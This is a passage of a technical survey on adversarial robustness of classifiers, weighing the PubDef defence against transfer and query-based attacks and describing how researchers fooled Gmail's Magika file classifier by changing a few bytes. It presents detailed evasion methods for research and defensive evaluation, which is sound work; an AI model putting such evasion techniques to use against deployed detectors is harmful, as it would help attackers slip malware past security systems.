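For CIFAR-100, Bunzel also gives a larger average of 17.5 points, which includes comparisons with architectures that are similar but not identical. That figure is probably too high, because the gap reported for one WideResNet-70-16 implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-100, exactly the score Bunzel quotes for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10.

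According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may miss later progress. Research on the trade-off continues, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with eleven others on a small network. One of these, from 2020, has 81.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% under white-box attack. Larger models and more synthetic data should continue to help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which white-box robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

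### How many attacks make PubDef worthwhile?

We can find PubDef's break-even share of attacks in the same way as for the networks of Pinot and colleagues. Let $\rho$ again be the share of inputs that are attacks. Let $C_U$ and $C_P$ be the clean accuracies of the undefended network and PubDef, and $A_P$ PubDef's accuracy under attack. If the undefended network fails on every attack, the two have the same overall accuracy when

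$$(1-\rho)\,C_U = (1-\rho)\,C_P + \rho\,A_P,$$

which gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{C_U - C_P}{(C_U - C_P) + A_P}.$$

PubDef's break-even point on CIFAR-100 is 5.3/(5.3 + 50.8), or 9.4%. It is 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet. For the white-box baselines in the PubDef comparison, the same formula gives 14% on CIFAR-10, 28% on CIFAR-100 and 32% on ImageNet. If private copies kept 47% accuracy under transfer attacks, as estimated earlier, the baseline figures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet would be about 21% and 27%.

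For comparison, the phishing study that NIST recounts found that about 2% of the samples the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial, and the share among all inputs was presumably lower. On these numbers, PubDef's gain in accuracy under attack clearly outweighs its loss in clean accuracy only on CIFAR-10. Even there, the break-even share of adversarial inputs is uncertain because the 0.2-point loss is so small. With the DynamicAcc network, which loses 1.1 points, the break-even share would be 1.2%.

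The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which favour PubDef:

- An undefended network with secret weights would probably survive some transfer attacks. If it kept 20% accuracy, the thresholds would rise to 0.3% on CIFAR-10, 14.7% on CIFAR-100 and 4.0% on ImageNet.
- Every attacker uses the most damaging of the 264 attacks. Weaker attacks would do less harm to both networks.
- All mistakes cost the same. If failing on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the CIFAR-100 threshold falls to about 1%.
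- The number of attacks stays the same after the operator installs the defence, although some attackers may give up or switch methods.
- The operator adds nothing else that lowers clean accuracy, such as noise against query-based attacks.

The same formula can compare versions of PubDef. On ImageNet, DynamicLoss gains 4.4 points of adversarial accuracy over Random but loses 0.4 points of clean accuracy, so it is better only if more than 8% of inputs are attacks. On CIFAR-10, training on all 24 source models gains about one point of adversarial accuracy and loses about one point of clean accuracy, so it is better only if attacks outnumber ordinary inputs. *Robust Alignment* scores methods by the plain average of clean and adversarial accuracy, which suits an operator who expects half of all inputs to be attacks.

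### If some attackers have the weights

If a share $w$ of the attackers have obtained the target's weights, PubDef and the undefended network both fail against those attackers, so $A_P$ in the formula becomes $(1-w)A_P$. The table gives the share of inputs that must be attacks for PubDef to break even with the undefended network.

| Attackers with the weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
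| None | 0.2% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 51.1% | 22.2% |

A few white-box attackers hardly change the result, because the undefended network does no better against them. If all attackers have the network's weights, PubDef never makes up for the clean accuracy it loses.

White-box attackers matter more when PubDef is compared with a network that had white-box adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, PubDef has higher overall accuracy than its published baseline at any attack rate, as long as no more than about 25% of attackers have the weights. If all attackers have the weights, PubDef is still more accurate overall until attacks exceed about 16% of inputs, because it makes far fewer mistakes on clean images.

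The range of attack rates that favours PubDef is much narrower when the alternative is the WideResNet-94-16. If every attacker has the weights, the WideResNet has higher overall accuracy than PubDef once about 3% of inputs are attacks. It also breaks even with the undefended network at 3.1% to 3.4%, whether attackers have its weights or only surrogates, assuming the earlier estimate of 82% accuracy under transfer attacks. On ImageNet, the Swin-L breaks even with the undefended ResNet-50 at 2.9% even if every attacker has its weights, which is almost the same as PubDef's threshold when no attacker has PubDef's weights.

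## Measurements across public models: which surrogates fool defended targets

Several of the estimates above depend on how well attacks transfer to a robust network whose weights are secret. Recent studies have measured this on many public models by attacking each target only with inputs crafted on other models. None included a PubDef network, so they provide only indirect evidence about PubDef.

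### Nine attacks and 181 models

The largest of these studies is *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Lucas Fenaux, Christopher Srinivasa and Florian Kerschbaum. They collected 190 public classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and kept the 181 that worked with all nine attack algorithms. They used 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets, so no attack used its target's own weights. The perturbation bounds were the usual 8/255 and 4/255.

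The defended models came from RobustBench, and most had some form of white-box adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues ranked them by accuracy under AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard white-box test. For each dataset, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust model as surrogates.

The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates. The figures are averages over the nine algorithms and, for defended surrogates, over the three models.

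| Targets | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

On both datasets, attackers did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. The averages understate the effect for a competent attacker because they include several algorithms that hardly work on defended targets. One of the best algorithms was VNI-FGSM, which uses momentum and corrects each step for how much the gradient varies nearby. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, it added 3.40 points of error with undefended surrogates and 17.19 points with the median defended surrogate.

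The clearest exception is LGV, which keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking. With the median defended surrogate, it added 85.9 points of error to undefended CIFAR-10 targets, over three times as much as any other algorithm with that surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness, effectively leaving it undefended. Attackers can't do this training under TAPM, but they could use VNI-FGSM, which doesn't need it, with any downloaded robust model.

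### What tests with undefended surrogates miss

Many published tests of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates. The defended CIFAR-10 targets averaged 87.7% accuracy on clean images, 83.1% under the best attack from undefended surrogates, and 70.5% under VNI-FGSM from the median defended surrogate. Testing with only undefended surrogates would therefore have shown a drop of 4.6 points, when an attacker could cause one of 17.2. On ImageNet, the drops were 3.7 and 8.1 points.

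*RobustBlack* reports that LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2020, which makes the defence look almost perfect. Using robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 points across attacks and targets. Against the most robust models, the BASES attack's success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, although BASES also queries the target to set each surrogate's weight.

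In the short AAMAS 2026 version of their paper, Fenaux and colleagues urge researchers to include defended surrogates in their tests. Sitawarin and colleagues had already done so for PubDef, using 24 surrogates, half of which were robustly trained.

Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether more robust models make better surrogates. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box accuracy, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. For every algorithm, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the damage its attacks did was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness against white-box attacks is not a significant factor. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

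PubDef first picks its robust source models by this kind of ranking. If robustness poorly predicts how well a surrogate's attacks transfer, the rule for swapping models later matters more than the initial choice.

### Should an operator hide the defence?

If attackers do better by matching the target, an operator may gain from not revealing whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues study this as a game in which each side chooses a defended or an undefended model. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs in per cent are:

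| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

As in the earlier example with T1 and T2, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players have to randomise.

Suppose the defender uses the undefended model with probability $q$. The expected error rate is

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q \quad \text{with an undefended surrogate},$$
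$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q \quad \text{with a defended one}.$$

The two are equal at $q = 6.40/29.72$, or 21.5%, where the error rate is 36.07%. The same calculation shows that the attacker should use an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time.

In the second version of the game, the defender must pick one model and reveal the choice before the attacker moves. The undefended model would then have an error rate of 58.16% and the defended one 36.41%, so the defender picks the defended model. The defender does 0.34 points worse than in the first game, a difference of 17 of the 5,000 test images.

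The 0.34-point difference hardly matters, and it comes from randomising, which the rules of the disclosure game don't allow, rather than from openness. A defender who announced the 21.5% but kept each draw secret would still get 36.07%, while one who always used the defended model without disclosing it would get 36.41% once attackers guessed.

Even the gain from randomising comes mostly from clean accuracy rather than security. Attacks from a defended surrogate added 10.6 points of error to undefended models and 8.1 to defended ones. The undefended models still have lower total error in the bottom row of the table because they make fewer mistakes on clean images, 24.2% against 28.3%. If the payoff counted only the added error, the defended model would be the better choice against both surrogates, and the defender would have no reason to randomise.

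The results for the other algorithms are similar. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the algorithm, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10.

However, the game assumes an attacker who knows that the operator is playing well. A real attacker may know only how common defended models are. With the payoffs above, a defended surrogate is better only if the probability that the target is defended exceeds 78.5%. If most operators do not defend their models, an attacker who knows nothing else about the target should use an undefended surrogate. Announcing the defence would then raise the error rate by 6.4 points, from 30.01% to 36.41%. For VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the increase would be 13.8 points.

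Keeping a defence secret can therefore help while defences are rare, but an attacker allowed to submit two images can get around this by making one on each kind of surrogate. PubDef's published scores already assume the attacker knows the defence, so disclosing it would not lower them.

### A stricter test

The success rate of a transfer attack also depends heavily on the perturbation bound. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the common ImageNet bound of 16/255 exaggerates transfer, because such large changes can damage a picture enough to confuse many models that share no particular weakness. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who published the 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks.) Their stricter protocol has four parts:

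- The main test uses a bound of 4/255 and counts any wrong label as a success.
- A second test keeps the bound of 16/255 but requires one particular wrong label.
- A third compares a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture.
- The test images are ones that all the compared models classify correctly before the attack.

OPS, a recent algorithm that averages over transformed copies of the picture, was the strongest attack tested. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled three other undefended classifiers 71.9% of the time on average at 16/255, but only 14.3% at the stricter bound of 4/255. When it had to produce a particular label at 16/255, it succeeded 11.7% of the time.

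Sharing an architecture did not help the attacker much. At 4/255, PGD examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, and examples from the robust one fooled the ordinary one in 5.6%. The other six algorithms reached at most 2.2% and 6.4%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues then took four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures and attacked each with examples crafted on the others. PGD succeeded 5.8% of the time on average and OPS 5.9%, and the highest PGD rate for any pair was 13.6%. Transfer between robust models is thus stronger than transfer from the ordinary ResNet-50 to its robust version, but still modest.

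White-box PGD fooled these classifiers only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so part of the low transfer rate reflects their general robustness. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives 10% to 32%, with an average of 18%. That is far below the 60% used above to estimate how private copies of robust networks would do under transfer attacks. The 60% came from the best of 264 attacks on CIFAR-10, whereas these rates are for one algorithm and one surrogate at a time. Still, the difference suggests that the earlier ImageNet estimates may understate how well white-box adversarial training resists transfer attacks, which would make PubDef's advantage there smaller.

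To find out why robust models share weaknesses, Wang and colleagues compared the parts of the image that each model is sensitive to. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value and recorded only whether it was clearly positive, clearly negative or close to zero. They measured the cosine similarity between these maps for each pair of models. The similarity was near zero whenever either model was undefended, and consistently positive between robust models, even when their architectures differed. This agrees with the formula of Demontis and colleagues, in which transfer attacks do more damage when the models' gradients are better aligned.

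### When robust surrogates beat ordinary ones everywhere

*Defense That Attacks*, by Mohamed Awad and colleagues, reports much stronger transfer between robust models. The researchers took 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small architectures as surrogates and of eight larger ones as targets. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the picture, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the targets' percentage accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

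| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

In the second column, adversarially trained targets lose 51 points to attacks from robust surrogates and only 16 to attacks from ordinary ones, which matches what Fenaux and colleagues found. In the first column, robust surrogates also work better against ordinary targets, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found them far worse.

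The bound is the most likely reason. Awad and colleagues attacked with changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet, but trained their robust models with a bound of only 2/255. Even at 5/255, white-box PGD left none of those models with more than 13% accuracy, so they hardly count as defended targets at 16/255.

The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that transfer depends on the size of the bound. At 16/255, plain PGD on a robust Swin-B transformer fooled undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. Transfer between their robust classifiers rose from 5.8% at 4/255 to 37.2% at 16/255. Changes must be large to fool a robust model, and when the bound is large enough, they apparently fool almost any classifier. At the bounds in PubDef's tests, the pattern Fenaux and colleagues reported is the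 better guide.

Architecture still mattered in some surrogate-target pairs. Attacks from an adversarially trained ViT-Tiny reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ViT-Base, a larger transformer of the same design, to 6.9%, while attacks from the robust convolutional surrogates reduced it only to between 17% and 22%. An ordinary DenseNet-121 was also a better surrogate than a robust DenseNet-121 against the ordinary DenseNet-201. An attacker who can guess the target's architecture may therefore do better with a similar model than with the best general surrogate.

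### One attack on many purifiers

Wang and colleagues found the strongest transfer between purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. They tested eight, from simple blurring and JPEG compression to five methods based on diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it step by step. Each purifier passed its output to the same ordinary ResNet-50.

The attacker ran PGD on a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model called DDIM, together with the classifier. Because the purifier is random, each of the 40 steps averaged the gradient over five passes. At 4/255, these examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for PGD on the classifier alone.

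Both averages include the classifier without any purifier. Without that case, they are 79.5% and 16.5%. The lowest rate against any purifier was 58.0%, so hiding which one the operator uses, or switching between them at random, would not have helped much. The purifiers caused some of the errors, since they made the classifier wrong on about 7% of unaltered pictures.

A more important qualification is that every target contained the same classifier as the surrogate, with the same weights, so the attacker had to guess only the purifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, because examples crafted through a simple blur fooled four of the five diffusion pipelines at most 16% of the time. This shows that the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but not how often the attack would succeed against a classifier the attacker had never seen.

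The 80.4% is therefore a fair warning for operators who put a secret purifier in front of a downloaded classifier, but it is little evidence about operators whose classifier is also private. It may also apply to MAPE, although MAPE's purifier was not among the eight and, unlike a blur or JPEG compression, is trained on adversarial examples.

### If someone publishes a PubDef network

A PubDef network resists attacks from robust surrogates, but on clean images and under white-box attack it performs much like an undefended network, so neither category in these studies fully describes it.

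If defended surrogates do the most damage to defended targets, training on robust sources clearly makes sense. PubDef also does much worse without its ℓ2 or corruption-robust source, which supports this choice. But the rule about matching surrogates does not fully predict which attacks work on PubDef, since the most damaging one on ImageNet came from an ordinary ResNet-50.

Attackers could use a published PubDef network as a surrogate against other PubDef networks. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test this, and nobody seems to have tested it since.

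The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Wang and colleagues, on systems that answer questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and swapped the part that reads the image, using CLIP's ordinary encoder and three robust ones. Attacks on CLIP almost never transferred to the robust encoders. Two of the robust encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, use similar methods of adversarial fine-tuning without labels. Attacks crafted on one did 86% to 91% as much damage to the other as white-box attacks did. The third, TeCoA, uses a different method, and transfer between it and the other two reached only 43% to 51% of the white-box rate. More similar defences therefore seem to share more weaknesses, though the shared language model probably also helped the attacker.

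Two PubDef networks could be even more alike, since they might train on the same stored images. Both would then be vulnerable in the same directions, so a small perturbation found by white-box PGD on the first might well fool the second. White-box attacks on PubDef succeed so easily that even partial transfer could do serious damage.

Attacks outside the directions a PubDef network trains on may still transfer poorly to it, because there it may behave like an ordinary network, and ordinary networks can have quite individual weaknesses. On ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended classifiers only 2.8% of the time. The CIFAR-10 results are less reassuring. With a bound of 8/255, VNI-FGSM examples from undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended targets to 85.6%.

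A direct test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train two PubDef networks on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting weights, run the 11 algorithms on one, and measure the accuracy of the other. By Sitawarin and colleagues' compute formula, making the images and training both networks would take $16T + 2 \times 40T = 96T$, less than half the compute of one 200-epoch white-box training run. Repeating the test with different source models would show whether operators can protect themselves by choosing their own source models. If the attack worked, researchers would also need to check whether a network retrained to resist it was just as vulnerable to attacks from its own copies.

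## Full access, repeated queries and privately trained surrogates

A TAPM attacker has no copy of the target's weights, sends few inputs and trains no models. PubDef's scores depend on all three restrictions, and an operator can't always enforce them.

### An attacker with the weights

White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, whereas the white-box baseline on CIFAR-10 keeps 58.0% under RobustBench's attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this and recommend PubDef only where the operator can keep the weights secret. A model inside a product may not stay secret, because attackers can reverse-engineer the software, and Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work on Google's phishing-page filter and Tesla's Autopilot.

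### Up to 1,000 queries

The Square attack works on any model that returns confidence scores, without gradients or a surrogate. The attacker picks a square patch at a random position in the picture, shifts the colours inside it and submits the result. They keep the change if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the other labels. Otherwise they discard it and try another.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after the stated number of queries per picture.

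| Training | CIFAR-10, 100 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-100, 1,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| White-box adversarial training | 77.9 | 67.3 | 41.0 | 57.6 |
| PubDef | 55.2 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 32.3 |

PubDef slows the attacker on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it does slightly worse than the undefended network. It is far weaker than white-box training on all three datasets.

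These scores are also consistent with the suspicion that two of the white-box baselines were on the attacker's list in the transfer test. The CIFAR-10 baseline, which was not on the list, scores about the same under 1,000 queries (67.3%) as under the worst transfer attack (68.8%). The other two score much higher under queries than under the worst transfer attack (41.0% against 32.8% on CIFAR-100, and 57.6% against 36.2% on ImageNet), as we would expect if their transfer scores came from attacks on their own weights. The ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence, though, because 1,000 queries are evidently too few to break even the undefended network completely.

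An attacker learns less from each query if the operator returns only the label. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how large a change two label-only attacks needed after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, where the usual bound is 8 levels per colour value, the average was 7 levels for the undefended network, 12 for PubDef and 39 for the white-box baseline. On ImageNet, the average was at least 30 levels for all three networks, far above the bound of 4. Many pictures may need much smaller changes than the average, but withholding the scores is a sensible first step because it does not reduce clean accuracy.

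### Adding noise to each query

An operator who must return scores can make them noisy by adding fresh random noise to every picture before the model classifies it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studied this very simple method.

Let $f(x)$ be the correct label's lead on picture $x$. Many query-based attacks estimate how $f$ changes along a random direction $u$ by submitting the picture twice, once with a small probe of size $\mu$:

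$$\frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}.$$

With the defence, the attacker instead gets

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent draws of Gaussian noise and $\nu$ is its size. The Square attack compares scores in the same way, so the noise disrupts it too.

Suppose a probe lowers the lead by 0.01, while noise shifts each answer by about 0.03 in either direction. The difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so the attacker judges the direction correctly only 59% of the time. Submitting each picture ten times and averaging the answers raises this to 77%, but takes ten times as many queries. The attacker can also use a larger probe, but the estimate then describes the model's behaviour further from the picture and is less useful.

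Qin and colleagues conclude that the ratio $\nu/\mu$ determines how well the defence works, and their experiments support this. Their theorems are weaker evidence. They give only upper limits on how much the noise can mislead or slow the attacker, so they don't guarantee any minimum protection.

### What the noise costs

Sitawarin and colleagues added this noise to their CIFAR-10 networks. The noise size is a standard deviation on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, so 0.02 is about 5 levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

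| Noise | Training | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Undefended | 92.0 | 71.0 | 53.2 |
| 0.01 | White-box adversarial training | 85.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| 0.01 | PubDef | 92.6 | 81.4 | 75.6 |
| 0.02 | Undefended | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| 0.02 | White-box adversarial training | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.02 | PubDef | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

The noise raises PubDef's accuracy under 1,000 queries from 8.8% to as much as 79.8%, but it removes a good part of PubDef's advantage in clean accuracy. Without noise, PubDef has 96.1% clean accuracy, 10.8 points more than the white-box baseline. The lead shrinks to 7.4 points with noise of 0.01 and to 3.9 points with noise of 0.02. The noise lowers the baseline's clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points, presumably because adversarial training had already made the baseline less sensitive to small changes.

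Sitawarin and colleagues write that PubDef with noise is about one point more robust than white-box training with noise. This is true for 1,000 queries at a noise level of 0.02, but at 0.01 white-box training is ahead by 0.9 points. The two are about equally robust, and PubDef's advantage is its higher clean accuracy.

PubDef looks much better for an operator who has already decided to add noise. At a noise level of 0.01, its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the undefended network with the same noise, and its accuracy under a 1,000-query attack is 22.4 points higher. At 0.02, its accuracy is 13.6 points higher under attack and 0.3 points lower on clean images.

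For an operator who would otherwise run an undefended network without noise, attacks must be more frequent to justify switching to PubDef. If every attacker uses 1,000 queries, PubDef with noise of 0.01 breaks even when attackers target 4.7% of pictures, and with noise of 0.02 when they target 8.5%, not counting the trial queries. Against transfer attacks and without noise, the threshold on CIFAR-10 was 0.2%.

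### A more patient attacker

The 1,000-query scores probably overstate how well the noise protects the model. Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and a somewhat larger perturbation, 0.05 instead of 8/255 (about 0.03). With noise of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the Square attack failed on 30.1% of pictures when the attacker used each answer singly, but on only 12.1% when the attacker averaged ten answers at a time within the same query limit.

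They also compared defences against attackers who had tuned both the probe size and the averaging. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet-28-10, in per cent.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Square attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 2.0 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning on noisy pictures, noise of 0.05 | 92.4 | 37.8 |
| White-box adversarial training | 89.5 | 49.9 |
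| White-box adversarial training, noise of 0.05 | 87.4 | 73.0 |

Noise alone gives little protection against this attacker, but adding it to white-box training still raises accuracy by 23 points. PubDef's robustness is uncertain because it depends so heavily on the noise. If an attacker could average the noise away completely, accuracy would drop to at most 8.8% for PubDef and at most 67.3% for white-box training.

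Fine-tuning on noisy images let Qin and colleagues more than double the noise while losing only 1.2 points of clean accuracy. Combining this fine-tuning with PubDef might recover some of the clean accuracy lost to the noise, but Sitawarin and colleagues did not try it.

Monitoring the queries has no direct effect on clean accuracy. The operator stores past queries and rejects new ones that look too similar, because an attack consists of many small variations on one picture. Qin and colleagues object that an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, which forces the operator to store and search a very long history. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) acknowledges that recent monitoring systems did remarkably well against the best attacks of the time, but concludes that they are not yet secure.

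*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that the published success rates of query-based attacks, over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, do not carry over to commercial cloud services, partly because researchers often make mistakes when testing the attacks. Monitoring is therefore worth having, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to enforce TAPM's ban on queries.

### Surrogates that the attacker trains

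Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined, well-financed attacker could probably train a private surrogate by collecting images and either paying people to label them or using the target model's labels, and then perhaps get past PubDef. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The original test offers a little evidence on privately trained surrogates, because Sitawarin and colleagues trained four ordinary CIFAR-100 surrogates themselves. PubDef used only one ordinary source model on that dataset, so at least three of the four were new to it. None of the four reduced its accuracy below 50.8%, its worst score overall. An attacker probably gains little by training another ordinary network on the same images instead of downloading one.

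Surrogates unlike any in the public collections pose the greater danger. An attacker could copy the PubDef recipe, invent a kind of training outside the four source groups, or train a generator against a whole class of models, as Bose and colleagues did. The best guide to the possible damage is the experiment that left out whole source groups, in which PubDef lost between 5 and 32 points. PubDef already trains on adversarially trained models, so an attacker who only added adversarial training to a private surrogate might not gain much.

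A private surrogate also works less well if the attacker has to guess at the target's data. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran about 13,000 tests with 14 attacks and found that the attacks were noticeably weaker when the surrogate and the target differed in data source, class balance or architecture. This benefits an operator with unusual private data.

### Learning rates and two kinds of attacker

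The closest work to a test with private surrogates is *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026), which does not include PubDef. It examines whether ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, affect robustness to transfer and query-based attacks. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, changing one setting at a time. The transfer attacker had ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings, and searched for changes that made all ten misclassify an image. The query attacker ran the Square attack with 500 queries. Both attacked 1,000 test images with changes bounded by 8/255, and the scores are the percentage of images whose label the attack failed to change.

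| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |

A lower learning rate makes a network more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. It also lowers clean accuracy considerably. The network that keeps 48% accuracy under the transfer attack loses 12 points of clean accuracy, about the usual loss from white-box adversarial training. The trade-off is worse on ImageNet, where reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the transfer score from 11% to 21% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 56% and the query score from 34% to 23%.

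Zimmer and Karame explain the pattern by how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. A low learning rate tends to produce a more sharply curved loss, whose gradients align less well with those of smoother surrogates, so fewer attacks transfer. But smaller changes to the image can then fool the model, and an attacker who can use the target's own scores finds them more easily.

The formal argument about transfer is weaker than the experimental evidence. The bound on the probability of transfer rises when the target is more curved and falls when the gradients are less similar. A low learning rate helps only if the second effect is larger, which the formula doesn't show.

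Larger batches also improved robustness to transfer attacks. With 2,048 pictures per batch, the size PubDef uses on the CIFAR datasets, ordinary networks and ensembles kept 26%. Some of PubDef's robustness might therefore come from its batch size. Testing an undefended network trained with the same batch size and kept off the attacker's list would show how much.

Zimmer and Karame also searched for the best combination of settings. The best single network had 87% clean accuracy and scored 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under query attacks. An adversarially trained network was much more robust, scoring 69% and 68%, and its clean accuracy was only one point lower, at 86%. Tuning the settings took far less compute than adversarial training.

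That 69% is also the best available measurement of white-box training against privately trained surrogates, and it is close to the 68.8% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured with public surrogates. However, all ten surrogates had ordinary training, and attacks from defended surrogates usually do more damage to defended targets.

### A malware scanner in service

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested transfer attacks on Gmail's malware detection system. Gmail scans attachments with specialised detectors, such as one for PDFs and another for Windows programs. A neural network called Magika helps decide which detector gets each file. It predicts the file type from 1,536 bytes taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to the wrong detector.

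Gmail was running the same Magika weights that Google had released as open-source software, so the attacker had full access to the target, which TAPM excludes. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to choose which bytes to change, and fooled Magika on 90% of files by changing only 13 bytes, while keeping each file valid and its malicious function intact. With Gmail's permission, they then emailed a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the .pdf extension first, because a separate rule would otherwise have sent the file to the PDF detector.

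The obvious remedy is to keep a private model that differs from the released one. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training method and can collect similar files, and they trained substitutes on data from a set of 20 million. They tried several defences:

| Private model | Transfer attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a new random start | 35% succeed with 10 changed bytes, and far more with many substitutes | Unaffected |
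| Reads a secret selection of bytes | Over 90% succeed with enough substitutes | Little affected |
| Trained on examples from the released model | Fail up to the number of bytes used in training, then nearly all succeed | 97% for 10 bytes, below 90% for 15 |
| Scrambles its input with a secret key | 20% succeed with 50 changed bytes and 512 substitutes | Slightly lower |

The first row shows why TAPM's ban on training matters. An attacker with one surrogate fails about two-thirds of the time, but one who trains many surrogates and fools them all at once succeeds almost as often as a white-box attacker.

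Of the published defences for deployed systems, the third is the most similar to PubDef. Nasr and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on the fixed public model, then trained the private model on those examples and on clean files. Clean accuracy had been 99%, and even the 10-byte version tripled the error rate to about 3%. This is a much worse trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy than PubDef's on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that an attacker can set a byte to any value but can change a colour value by only 8 levels out of 255. The experiment also used only one source model, so it doesn't show how well training with more varied sources, as PubDef does, would have worked.

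Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence, partly because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users. They also point out that an attacker could train substitutes in the same way.

Gmail adopted the last defence. It scrambles each block of 16 bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more, and trains its private model to classify the scrambled files. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell how changing a byte will alter the model's input, and substitutes trained with other keys predict the effect poorly. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Attackers can still succeed by changing many bytes, even at random, or by making many queries. It is also unclear whether the method would work for photographs, since scrambling destroys patterns that an image classifier may need.

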